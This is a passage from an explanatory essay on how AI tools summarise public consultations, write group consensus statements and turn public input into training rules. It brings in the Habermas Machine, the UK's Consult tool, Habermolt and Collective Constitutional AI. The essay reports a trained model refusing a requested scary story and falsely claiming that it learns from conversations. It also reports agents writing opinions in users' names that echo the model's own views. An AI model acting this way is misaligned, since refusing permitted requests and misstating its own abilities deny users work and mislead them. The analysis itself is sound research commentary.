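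Some of Mahajan's other evidence is weak. The summaries contain only 13% and 18% of the key phrases that participants used, which Mahajan considers inconsistent with good-faith compression. But each summary has 30 key phrases and each set of responses has more than 2,260, so a low share was inevitable. GPT-4o-mini also classified one sentence about education as a reversal of what people wanted. The sentence reports an emphasis on critical thinking "over narrow technical training", while the participants whose responses were closest to it wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace AI training. The sentence seems to weaken their view more than reverse it.

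BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, took a simpler approach in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. Its journalists counted keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and about AI harms in 34.6%. This method is crude, since the list for ethical harms includes "ethical" and "privacy", words that an enthusiast can use too. But the exercise exposes a gap in ISED's report, which has no figures for how many people held each view. When BetaKit asked how the ministry had weighted the responses, a spokesperson didn't address the question.

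We can't tell from this how much of the problem is due to AI. Officials reviewed the models' output at several stages and used it to draft the report, and nobody published a version written without AI for comparison. Officials can also play down disagreement without AI. Geist (2026) complained that ISED's summary of the expert reports, which it published alongside its summary of the public's answers, had turned hard choices into balanced ones. But ISED analyzed those reports with the same mix of models and reviewers, so the complaint doesn't show whether the models or the officials were responsible.

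### Sorting comments into themes

The UK government's tool, Consult, makes some of these losses easier to see. For each question, it drafts a list of themes from all the answers, and officials edit the list. A language model then assigns one or more themes to every answer, and officials can see how many people raised each theme. The father would count toward "teacher oversight", say, and the mother toward "pupils' privacy", if both themes were on the list.

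In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), Makinson, Lowe and colleagues at the Incubator for AI, the government unit that built Consult, tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers checked the themes Consult assigned to each answer and corrected them where necessary. The researchers then calculated an F1 score, which falls when the tool assigns a wrong theme or misses a right one. For example, if Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer adds C, the answer scores 0.8. The average score was 0.76, and the reviewers changed nothing in 60% of answers. In an earlier test on another consultation, two human reviewers' themes scored 0.81 when compared with each other.

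The figure of 0.76 is probably a little too high, because the reviewers were correcting existing answers and may have left in things they wouldn't have written themselves. Half of the checks took 23 seconds or less.

The average also doesn't show the kind of error that matters most here. Reviewers used the label "Other", meant for reasons that weren't on the list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No Reason Given". So in about 240 answers, Consult had recorded no reason where a reviewer thought there was one. If the father had been the only parent to mention teachers, the same error might have led the district to count him as a supporter or an opponent who didn't explain why.

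Not all of those 793 labels point to a lost reason. Reviewers sometimes used "Other" by mistake or to mark a negative tone. They also later concluded that Consult had identified most of the missing themes in its original list, and that these were removed when the list was shortened for use.

Makinson and colleagues argue that such errors hardly matter for policy because the ranking of themes stays nearly the same. That is mostly true of the common themes. But on the question they use as an illustration, Consult ranked theme A first, with 318 answers to theme B's 277, and after corrections B led by 329 to 250. A ranking is also the wrong test for small groups, because a theme at the bottom of the list can lose half its supporters and keep its rank.

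A later test compared how Consult and two groups of experts sorted answers to a national review of the water industry. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and the two groups, and 0.74 between the groups themselves. On this evidence, Consult is about as good at sorting answers as a trained person. The release also says that Consult agreed with *one or both* groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These figures are less suitable for comparison because Consult had two groups it could match and each group had only one.

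Accurate sorting doesn't guarantee that a view reaches the reader. For open questions, the Independent Water Commission (2025) published the five most common themes with percentages. When 361 people explained what else they wanted from the water system, the fifth theme appeared in 9% of answers, so a point that 30 of them made would not have been listed. The Commission chose to stop at five, and that choice would have had the same effect if people had done all the sorting. Water companies, regulators and campaign groups that sent long submissions had a better chance of getting their views to the reader, because policy experts read those submissions individually.

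The choice of model can matter too. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models distinguished support from opposition with average accuracies of 93% to 96% on comments that people had labeled. But when they named each comment's main argument in a word or two, GPT-5.4 produced an average of 237 different themes and Mistral Medium 137. About 13% of the combined theme names matched when the same model was given two differently worded prompts, compared with 3% when two different models were used. Some of this is a difference in vocabulary, since "cost" and "expense" would count as different themes, but the models also differed in how finely they divided the comments.

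Using a fixed list of 17 categories, which nutrition experts had drawn up in earlier research, removed the sharpest disagreements. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hides these disagreements rather than resolving them, because a comment that makes several arguments still has to go in one category. When a human annotator labeled 40 comments and then looked at the models' labels, many of the revisions introduced ideas that none of the models had proposed. Because there was only one annotator, this only hints that several models can miss the same thing. The father's comment would be hard to label even in the part of the task the models did well, since the instructions offered only "support" and "oppose".

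If a model's own weighting of issues affects which themes it proposes, some groups may start at a disadvantage. Spangher and colleagues asked models to criticize proposed US rules and compared the results with real comments. Most of the models came closest to government commenters, matching up to 68% of their claims, and were furthest from labor unions, matching as little as 26%. The models were writing their own comments, not summarizing other people's, so this doesn't show that they drop unions' points from summaries, though that would be worth testing.

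### Would people do better?

There is little evidence that human summarizers are fairer. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) checked whether summaries of Amazon and Yelp reviews gave different perspectives their proper share, and found that 100 human-written summaries did worse than summaries by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Product reviews are very different from comments on public policy, though, and the people who wrote those summaries may not have been trying to be balanced. The tests of Consult compare people and AI on actual consultations, but only at sorting answers, not at deciding what goes into the final text.

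A government could settle much of this with one consultation by having two teams summarize the same comments at the same length, one with AI and one without. The commenters would then rate both summaries without knowing which was which. The organizers would need to recruit enough raters from the small and hostile groups, because an average of all the ratings would mostly reflect the majority.

Governments may not wait for such a test. In May 2025 the UK government announced that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every answer, though they would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted answers into them. According to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the tool is still being tested on a small number of live consultations, with a wider rollout planned for 2027. If officials can read only some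 of the answers, the ones that Consult labels "No Reason Given" would be a good place to start. The Scottish consultation had 1,086 of them, which one person could read in about seven hours at 23 seconds each.

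## What is lost when an AI writes one statement for a whole group?

A summary of a consultation can report that parents disagree, but a *consensus statement*, a single text written to be acceptable to a whole group, has to deal with the disagreement in some other way. It can stick to a point that both sides accept, leave out the disputed matter, or use a word that each side understands differently. For example, the father and the mother who disagree about whether teachers should read their children's chats with an AI tutor understand "safeguards" differently.

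### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known system for writing such statements is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built mostly at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works like a mediator who talks to each party in private. Both of its language models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, and the experiments took place in 2023. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

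1. Up to five people each spend five minutes writing down their opinion, usually with reasons. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. One model writes 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to get several statements.
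5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each participant writes a critique of the winner. The first model uses the critiques to write new candidates, and the predicted and real votes take place again.
7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats each of the others head to head wins. (If there isn't one, the method looks at chains of victories.) Here is an invented vote among five parents:

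| Candidate statement | Father and one other | Mother and one other | Fifth parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher should read the chats | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| No teacher should read the chats | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |
| AI tutors need proper safeguards | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |

The statement about safeguards beats each of the others by three votes to two, although only one parent ranks it first. A mediator could reasonably be pleased with it, since nobody ranks it last. But the school can't learn from it what to do about the chats.

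Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. The father's third-place ranking means he would rather have no tutors at all, while the fifth parent's might mean only that the option is slightly worse than the two above it. This loss is deliberate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by several of the same researchers, explains that weighing one person's strength of feeling against another's rests on a questionable assumption. Counting strength of feeling would also let people gain influence by exaggerating.

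### What people thought of the statements

The research involved 5,734 adults in the UK. For the comparison with human mediators, 439 of them formed 75 groups, and one randomly chosen member of each group wrote statements for the others. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, but they had instructions and could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still agreed with them more when the researchers controlled for length.

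A preference for one text over another doesn't show that it leaves out less. A separate group of 155 people, who read the opinions and the statements as outsiders, gave better evidence on that. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. (Neither the machine nor the human mediators had critiques to work with in this comparison.)

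The critiques seem to help. In three sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred the revision only because they had put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine received them only in some cases. Participants ranked statements higher when the machine had used their critiques.

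In 66.6% of rounds, participants said that the final group statement best expressed their current view. In the rest, they chose their own original opinion. Yet they reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds. So in at least 27% of rounds, people preferred the group's text to their own even though they said their view hadn't changed. Perhaps the statement included points they agreed with but hadn't thought of in five minutes, which would make it a better record of their view than their own first draft.

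In other rounds, people's views did change. The researchers measured agreement in a group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. On average, the score rose by about eight points over a session. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When 372 other people only read and rated each other's opinions, their groups became no less divided. Mediation therefore seems to help produce the agreement that the statement describes, so we can't tell from people's approval at the end whether the statement matched what they thought at the start.

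### How much weight did the minority get?

To measure the influence of majorities and minorities, the researchers took the embeddings of two sentences for each question, one that says yes and one that says no, and drew a line between them. Every opinion and group statement then had a position along that line. They worked out what mixture of the majority's and minority's opinions would put the group statement where it was. In simplified form,

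$$s \approx (1-w)\,m + w\,n$$

where *s* is the statement's position, *m* and *n* are the average positions of the majority and the minority, and *w* is the minority's weight.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements was also 0.29. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36, more than their proportional share. If the majority were at 0.8 on the line and the minority at 0.2, this would move the statement from about 0.63 to 0.58.

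This is decent evidence that the machine's statements don't exclude the minority's views. The line is a rough measure, though, since people's positions on it had a correlation of 0.64 with the views they reported on a rating scale. A statement can also move toward the minority either by including the minority's objection or by making the majority's claim vaguer, and *w* might rise by the same amount in both cases.

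The line also covers only one disagreement. If the question is whether schools should use AI tutors, the father and the mother are both on the "yes" side, so *w* could be perfectly proportional even if the statement ignored their dispute about the chats. The statement could also leave out some of people's reasons. If opponents object to the tutors because of privacy and cost, a statement that mentions only cost may still give them their full weight.

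Sharoff (2026) points out in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that while the statements moved toward the minority, people more often moved toward the majority. In groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that this happened because people had seen more statements on the majority's side.

They also checked whether the machine was shifting people's views in one political direction. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Across the assembly's nine questions, groups whose statements leaned further toward "yes" were not significantly more likely to move toward "yes" themselves. That makes a large bias less likely but can't rule out a small one.

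### Is agreement the right goal?

Suppose all five parents approve the statement about safeguards. Several philosophers and political theorists would still object to how they reached agreement. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, raises doubts about the kind of agreement an AI consensus generator produces and how morally inclusive it is. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, describes Volpe's worry as a conflict between optimizing for consensus and deliberation as "communicative autonomy", roughly people's freedom to work out their positions by exchanging reasons. The five parents haven't exchanged reasons, so the father doesn't know why the mother wants the chats to be private, and he never had to answer her.

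Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the machine misapplies Habermas's theory. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith have to be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to get their way. That doesn't mean a good discussion must end in agreement, and Habermas called consensus "unattainable". But the machine always produces a winning statement. On Palomo Hernández's account, the process cannot end with the discovery that two positions are irreconcilable, which may be what the school board needs to know.

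Henrik Skaug Sætra raises a different problem in *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the *Communications of the ACM* blog. The experiments didn't measure whether people came to trust or respect those they disagreed with, so the results don't show whether a group resolved its tensions or only found what Sætra calls "a linguistic compromise".

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2024, when they wrote that a group statement can reflect a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process without fully sharing its view. In the 2026 assessment, Tessler, Evans and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could then take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*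 (2025) also notes that a developer could prompt the machine to highlight disagreement. On Sætra's point, participants often reported learning about other people's views, and the 2026 assessment treats how important trust and empathy are for a good proposal as an open empirical question.

This answers Palomo Hernández well on the form of the output, since a language model can describe a disagreement as easily as an agreement. It works less well for the machine actually tested, which the researchers trained to win endorsement. Nobody knows how often a statement that names a disagreement would win its elections. It might do well, because the father and the mother could both prefer "We disagree about whether teachers should read the chats" to a line about safeguards. Zaghouani proposes requiring every candidate statement to include a "tension" line that names unresolved conflicts, but hasn't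 tested the idea.

Volpe's objection is harder to meet. If part of the point of deliberation is for people to give each other reasons, a final statement can't make up for their not having done so, however it is worded. I expect this to matter more to parents who have to get along for years than to a board that needs a draft policy within days.

### From five people to a thousand

The experiments used groups of up to five. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that optimizing for endorsement in much larger groups might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They also warn that the model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English. Those people's votes in step 4 would then be inaccurate without their knowing it. As one remedy, they suggest showing participants the predictions and letting them correct any mistakes.

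For large groups, they propose working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Residents could check their own table's statement, which is much easier than checking a text based on a thousand opinions.

The layers could also lose a view that many people hold. If one person at every table shares the father's condition, 100 residents hold it, or 10% of the total. But each table may reasonably leave out a point that only one of its members raised. If they all do, the condition never reaches the second layer, and the machine can't restore it. Seating those 100 people together would protect their view, but someone would have to know in advance which views to look for.

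Other people may not take part at all. Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were skeptical of AI. They were reacting to a description rather than a working system, so some might change their minds. Still, a consensus statement about AI tutors would be misleading if the parents most opposed to AI had refused to help write it.

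### Agents that write opinions for absent people

With the Habermas Machine, people at least write their own opinions and cast the final votes. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built Habermolt, a public website where AI agents can do both, and studied it in *HABERMOLT*. An agent chats with its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions, joins those it seems to know enough about, and writes a short opinion on the user's behalf. Agents also propose consensus statements and rank each other's. The Schulze method picks a winner, which can change whenever a new statement arrives. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

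Users can edit anything their agents write, but few do. A statement can therefore become the consensus before any of the people it represents have read it.

Users can also have their agent interview them about a particular topic before it writes anything. Low and colleagues compared the results by measuring how similar the opinions within each discussion were, using the cosine between their embeddings:

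| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From stored memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| From an agent that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had substantial notes on their users. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. If anything, they went with slightly more similar opinions (a rank correlation of 0.15). Low and colleagues suspect that the models give their own usual answer to a question instead of using the information they have about the person. The agents that users ran elsewhere probably used a wider variety of models, so the similarity doesn't seem to be specific to one model. It also fits the earlier finding that a general interview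 barely helped GPT-5 predict people's choices.

The comparison is weak evidence, however. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who choose a topic and agree to be interviewed about it may hold more unusual views than other users. Low and colleagues say that differences between users can't be the whole explanation, but they didn't compare the same users under both conditions. Similar opinions can also be accurate, if the users agree. It would be more convincing to have agents write two opinions for the same person on the same question, one from memory and one after an interview, and ask the person which is closer to their view.

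The instructions for writing opinions may also cause a loss. They tell the agent to begin with a clear claim, to avoid "however" and other hedges, and not to present both sides. An agent that finds no clear view in its notes is supposed to say so. Low and colleagues wanted to prevent the balanced, noncommittal answers that language models often give. But a condition can look like a hedge, and "AI tutors belong in schools" follows these instructions better than what the father wrote. One of the few users who corrected their agent had to change "always expose" to "generally expose", with a narrow exception for national security.

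### Does a statement have to be vague to represent everyone?

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of turning the agents' opinions into one statement, and concluded that representativeness and actionability trade off. A statement that everyone recognizes as their own tends to be too general for an official to act on.

They applied each method to the same ten discussions and used two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, as judges. To measure representativeness, a judge read an agent's notes and opinion, then chose between the method's statement and a baseline statement that a model had written in one step. The score is the share of these choices that the method won, excluding any that changed when the two statements swapped order. The baseline scores 0.50 by definition.

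Actionability is a rating from 1 to 5. A statement of pure principle gets a 1, and one that reads like existing law gets a 5. To get a 4, a statement has to name who must do what and include at least one binding detail, such as a deadline.

| Method | Representativeness (GPT / Claude) | Actionability (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| One step, baseline | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One step, told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
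| One step, told to find a strongly held position | 0.42 / 0.71 | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Habermolt's own method | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Habermolt's rankings, counted differently | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| Model writes 15 varied statements, agents rank them | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| Model writes strongly held positions, agents rank them | 0.14 / 0.23 | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Agents each start from their own user's view, then rank | 0.20 / 0.37 | 1.8 / 1.5 |
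| The same, but a model picks the most acceptable of the top three | 0.23 / 0.42 | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| The same, but a model picks the easiest to disagree with | 0.13 / 0.11 | 1.9 / 1.2 |

Habermolt's method scored highest on representativeness with both judges, although its statements came out of weeks of activity. The instruction to be specific produced the most actionable statements, according to both judges. But the judges disagreed about whether those statements represented people. The GPT judge preferred them to the baseline 26% of the time, and the Claude judge preferred them 87% of the time.

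The trade-off between actionability and representativeness depends heavily on which judge one trusts. In the GPT judge's scores, moving from Habermolt's method to the specific prompt raises actionability by 1.7 points but lowers representativeness sharply, from 0.62 to 0.26. In the Claude judge's scores, it raises actionability by 1.4 points and lowers representativeness only from 0.93 to 0.87. Low and colleagues' main chart averages the two judges' scores, which gives the specific prompt a representativeness of about 0.57, far from either judge's score. Low and colleagues also write that agents don't recognize the specific statement as theirs, but this is true only of the GPT judge's results.

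The table as a whole also does not show more actionable methods scoring worse on representativeness. Across the ten methods, the correlation between the two scores is about zero for the GPT judge and about +0.44 for the Claude judge, though ten methods are too few to read much into either number. Only the specific prompt scored above 2.3 with either judge, so nearly all the evidence for a trade-off comes from one prompt in ten discussions. Both judges also relied on what the users' agents had written about them and could not ask the users themselves.

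A trade-off is still plausible, because naming an actor or a deadline gives people something to reject. Compare "Teachers should check the chats" with "The class teacher must read every chat within two school days." Almost anyone who accepts the second can accept the first, but a parent who worries about teachers' workload may accept only the first. If 80% of parents accept each of three details, and their objections are unrelated, just over half accept all three:

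$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.51$$

Habermolt's results give this some support. The site instructs agents to propose specific, actionable statements and to rank vague ones low, yet the winning statements averaged only 2.2 and 1.5. The rubric's example of a 2 is "AI systems should be transparent and accountable".

But detail can also win people over. The father might reject "Teachers should check the chats" because it could mean a glance once a year, and accept the stricter version. The outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than the human mediators', and the groups also preferred them, so in groups of five a statement can be both more informative and better liked. Whether a detail gains or loses support presumably depends on how many people insist on it and how many object. The judges may have disagreed because one marked the statements down for details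 that a user hadn't asked for and the other rewarded concrete ones, though Low and colleagues didn't test this.

They suggest that a designer who wants both qualities could have a model rewrite Habermolt's winning statement to be more specific. The rewrite would contain an actor or a deadline that nobody had voted on, so it would need another vote, preferably by the users themselves. It may be simpler to vote on the details separately. The five parents could approve "AI tutors need proper safeguards" and then vote on whether a teacher should read the chats, how soon, and whether a parent can opt out. If they split three to two on whether a teacher should read the chats, the school board should see that result next to the statement.

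## What is lost when public input becomes rules and scoring criteria?

A school board that receives a vague consensus statement can at least ask the parents what they meant. When a company turns public input into rules for training an AI model, another model usually applies those rules to thousands of answers without any check on what they were supposed to mean. Anything a rule leaves out is lost unless the model happens to supply it.

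The best-documented early attempt to turn public input into rules took place in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it.

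### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The researchers merged and reworded the statements by hand, so the losses here come from the method and not from an AI's misreading. Before merging, they moderated the statements down to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, and requests that they thought training on principles couldn't satisfy, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

They then kept the statements with the broadest support. Polis had sorted the voters into two groups, A and B, with different voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

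$$\text{consensus}(s)=P(\text{agree}\mid A,s)\times P(\text{agree}\mid B,s)$$

Multiplying the two groups' levels of support protects the smaller group, because a statement that one group rejects gets a low score however much the other likes it. The effective cutoff was 0.723, so a statement that 85% of each group supported would score 0.7225 and just miss. The researchers chose that cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, and had no independent reason for it.

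Two of the statements that failed contradicted each other. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both, among 21 examples to get the voting started. Under the final constitution, the model should encourage the common good and also respect freedom and human autonomy, but the constitution doesn't rank these values or mention that Americans disagree about the ranking. Leaving out both rankings was reasonable, since a single model can't follow both, but the constitution could have included a principle to treat the matter as disputed.

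Most of the merging looks harmless, as when "AI should be easily understandable" and a request for "clear and concise answers" became one principle. But merging "AI should only be used as a tool for good" with two broader statements produced a rule that AI should be "oriented towards the good, and contribute to the good of humans". This dropped the word "only" and turned a limit on what people may do with AI into a quality of the AI's answers.

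### When "never" becomes "least"

A model in this kind of training compares two answers at a time, so each statement also had to fit the template "Choose the response that…". "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", which changes little. But "AI should never control humans" was merged with two similar statements and became a preference for the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", which turned a ban into a matter of degree.

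The template also sets no limit on how far a principle applies. Someone who says an AI shouldn't be scary probably means it shouldn't frighten people who haven't asked for it, and any cooperative listener would assume so. The principle, "Choose the response that is least scary," leaves out that exception. When the researchers asked the model trained on the public constitution for a very scary story about death, it declined, whereas a model trained on Anthropic's own principles wrote one. We can't be sure this principle caused the refusal, since other principles in the public constitution discourage violence. The researchers had also picked prompts likely to bring out differences between the models.

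Another principle was "Choose the response that most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement." People who want an AI to learn from its mistakes presumably want it to stop making them, but this wording rewards an answer for describing learning. Asked whether it could learn new things, the model trained on the public's principles replied "Absolutely!" and said it got smarter with more data. The model trained on Anthropic's principles said that it couldn't. The first answer is misleading at best, because the model did not learn from its conversations. That answer is also hard to reconcile with the same constitution's many principles about honesty.

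A language model can do this rewording too. Kyrychenko and colleagues had one put 185 rules through the same two steps as the rule about personal data in the first section. They checked the results by hand and found that 88.5% needed no changes and about 21 did. One was "Choose the response that seems like a friend", which they changed to make the *assistant* seem like a friend. The model did well, but people checking its work this way would be unlikely to count the change from "never" to "least" as an error, because the template itself makes that change.

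Wording also affects how well a model follows a rule after training, but Kyrychenko and colleagues found conflicting results on whether positive or negative wording works better. They had Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, choose between answers using a single principle. Positively worded principles ("most reliable") had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices than negatively worded ones ("least unreliable"). After training, though, models tended to do best on prohibitions. The researchers trained a model on Anthropic's 58 principles and had a judge compare its answers with the original model's, one principle at a time. The trained model won 62.7% of the comparisons on avoiding aggression and only 25.7% on being friendly.

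Across all 58 principles, the trained model won 45.5% of comparisons, so the judge found that training had, on average, moved its answers slightly away from the principles. The training conversations were about avoiding harm, and the model did improve on safety tests. Perhaps it learned to refuse more often, and refusals seldom seem friendly. Both the trained model and the judge were small, so the numbers may not hold for the models of late 2026, but they are still a reason to test a trained model's behavior separately from the wording of its rules.

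### Nobody decides the trade-offs

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles to the model. In practice, much of the balance between values depends on how many principles cover each one. In Constitutional AI, the training method they used, the software typically draws one principle at random for each pair of answers, and a model picks the answer that fits it better. At least eight of the 75 public principles concern truth or accuracy, and only one mentions privacy. Principles about truth are therefore drawn at least eight times as often as the one about privacy, although nobody voted on how much more truth matters. The researchers merged duplicates partly to stop repetition from acting as a weight, but this only reduced the problem. They also gave a principle that barely passed the cutoff the same weight as one that nearly everyone supported.

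A model that reads the whole list at once still has to decide which principle takes priority. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that decision matters, using lists of principles that language models had inferred from people's choices between chatbot answers. Either a model read the list and picked an answer, or each principle got one vote and the majority won. The two methods picked the same answer only 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

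Individual principles were ambiguous too. When two different models both thought that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed 73.0% of the time on which answer it favored. A single model checked against itself agreed 80.5% of the time, so some of the disagreement between models is inconsistency. Clifford and colleagues had models rewrite weak principles using cases where those principles had succeeded and failed. This raised the agreement between the two methods of combining principles from 73.4% to 78.4%, but more than one choice in five still depended on which method someone had decided to use.

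It is hard to say how much of the public's view reached the trained model. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, about half of the ideas in the public's list overlap with those in the company's own. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories of a social bias test, and the two were about equal at language and math. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and they did not test whether participants thought it behaved as they had wanted.

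### Inferring rules from rankings

People can agree on a principle such as "be fair" and still disagree about what it requires in a given conversation. OpenAI avoided this problem in 2025 by asking people about specific conversations first. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts whose ideal answer is a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings.

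OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared participants' rankings of answers with those of GPT-5 Thinking. The model read the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and ranked the same answers by what it seemed to require. Participants, who did not read the Spec, agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

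The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI concedes that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. If the model filled gaps in the Spec with what people usually like, the figure overstates how closely the written rules match public opinion.

The researchers then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules:

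- **Automated:** a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the GPT-5 ranking closer to people's rankings.
- **Researcher-led:** a researcher read through people's responses and proposed changes. A model then judged whether people's written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or had no bearing on it.

In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated route missed. OpenAI gives only this example, so we can't tell how often such misses happened, but the way the automated route selects rules makes them likely. It selects rules that improve agreement across many rankings, and a rule that matters in very few conversations can't improve agreement much, however important those conversations are. The researcher-led route can catch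 such a rule, but one person can't read the responses of a million people.

OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others. They did not check the final proposals with the participants, and they say their interpretation may not match what people meant. This check would have been fairly easy to add, since 685 of the participants came back for a later OpenAI study.

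### From fifteen criteria to four

That later study tested a set of rubrics from the same exercise. Participants had ranked the answers and rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt, from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the results in *CoVal* as a dataset with two versions.

Language models first removed criteria that were irrelevant, unclear, self-contradictory or too subjective to apply. The researchers give "be neutral and take a position on one side" as an example of a contradiction. It is contradictory if taken literally, but the writer may have meant that the model should present both sides fairly and then say which is stronger, and an interviewer could have asked whether that was the intent. After this step, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained, an average of 15.4 per prompt.

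The full version keeps all of these, including the ones that conflict. Each criterion that an answer satisfies contributes

$$\bar r\times n^{1/4}$$

to its score, where $\bar r$ is the average rating and *n* is the number of people who gave one. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average contributes 12. Only the author of a handwritten criterion rated it, so one that its author rated 10 contributes 10. A single person with a strong view therefore counts for a lot.

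For the short version, language models, with human review, reworded every "avoid" criterion as a "do", merged similar criteria, and selected up to four that had high ratings and didn't conflict. About 95% of prompts have four. The selected criteria all count equally, so the short version no longer shows how strongly people felt about each one.

One of the prompts asks whether universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, would help the US economy. The full version has 13 criteria for it:

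| What participants asked for | What the short version contains |
|---|---|
| Data, studies, and examples from history and other countries (four criteria) | One criterion about evidence from pilots and studies |
| Both sides of the argument, and no one-sided stance (three criteria) | Thorough pros and cons, so that users can reach their own conclusion |
| No hints that poorer people are lazy | Nearly the same |
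| Serious treatment of the possibility that people would work less, and consideration of a payment small enough to keep them working (two criteria) | One criterion about work incentives, "including how subsistence-level UBI designs can preserve incentives" |
| Neutrality "unless there is overwhelming evidence" either way | Nothing |
| No moral or policy points unrelated to the economy | Nothing |
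| A brief introduction to where the idea came from | Nothing |

Much of this is good editing. Merging four requests for evidence into one loses little, and few people will miss the history lesson. The neutrality criterion is different because it has an exception, like the father's "only if a teacher reads what they tell her". The short list drops that exception, so an answer that leaves the conclusion to the user gets full credit no matter how strong the evidence is. This may not matter for basic income, where the evidence is probably not overwhelming in either direction, but it would matter if a model learned from many such rubrics to stay neutral on questions that the evidence has settled.

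The criterion about work changed in a less obvious way. One participant wanted the model to take seriously the possibility that basic income discourages work, and another wanted it to consider a version of basic income that avoids this. After the two requests were merged, an answer that discusses the first person's worry at length but leaves out such a version no longer fully meets the criterion.

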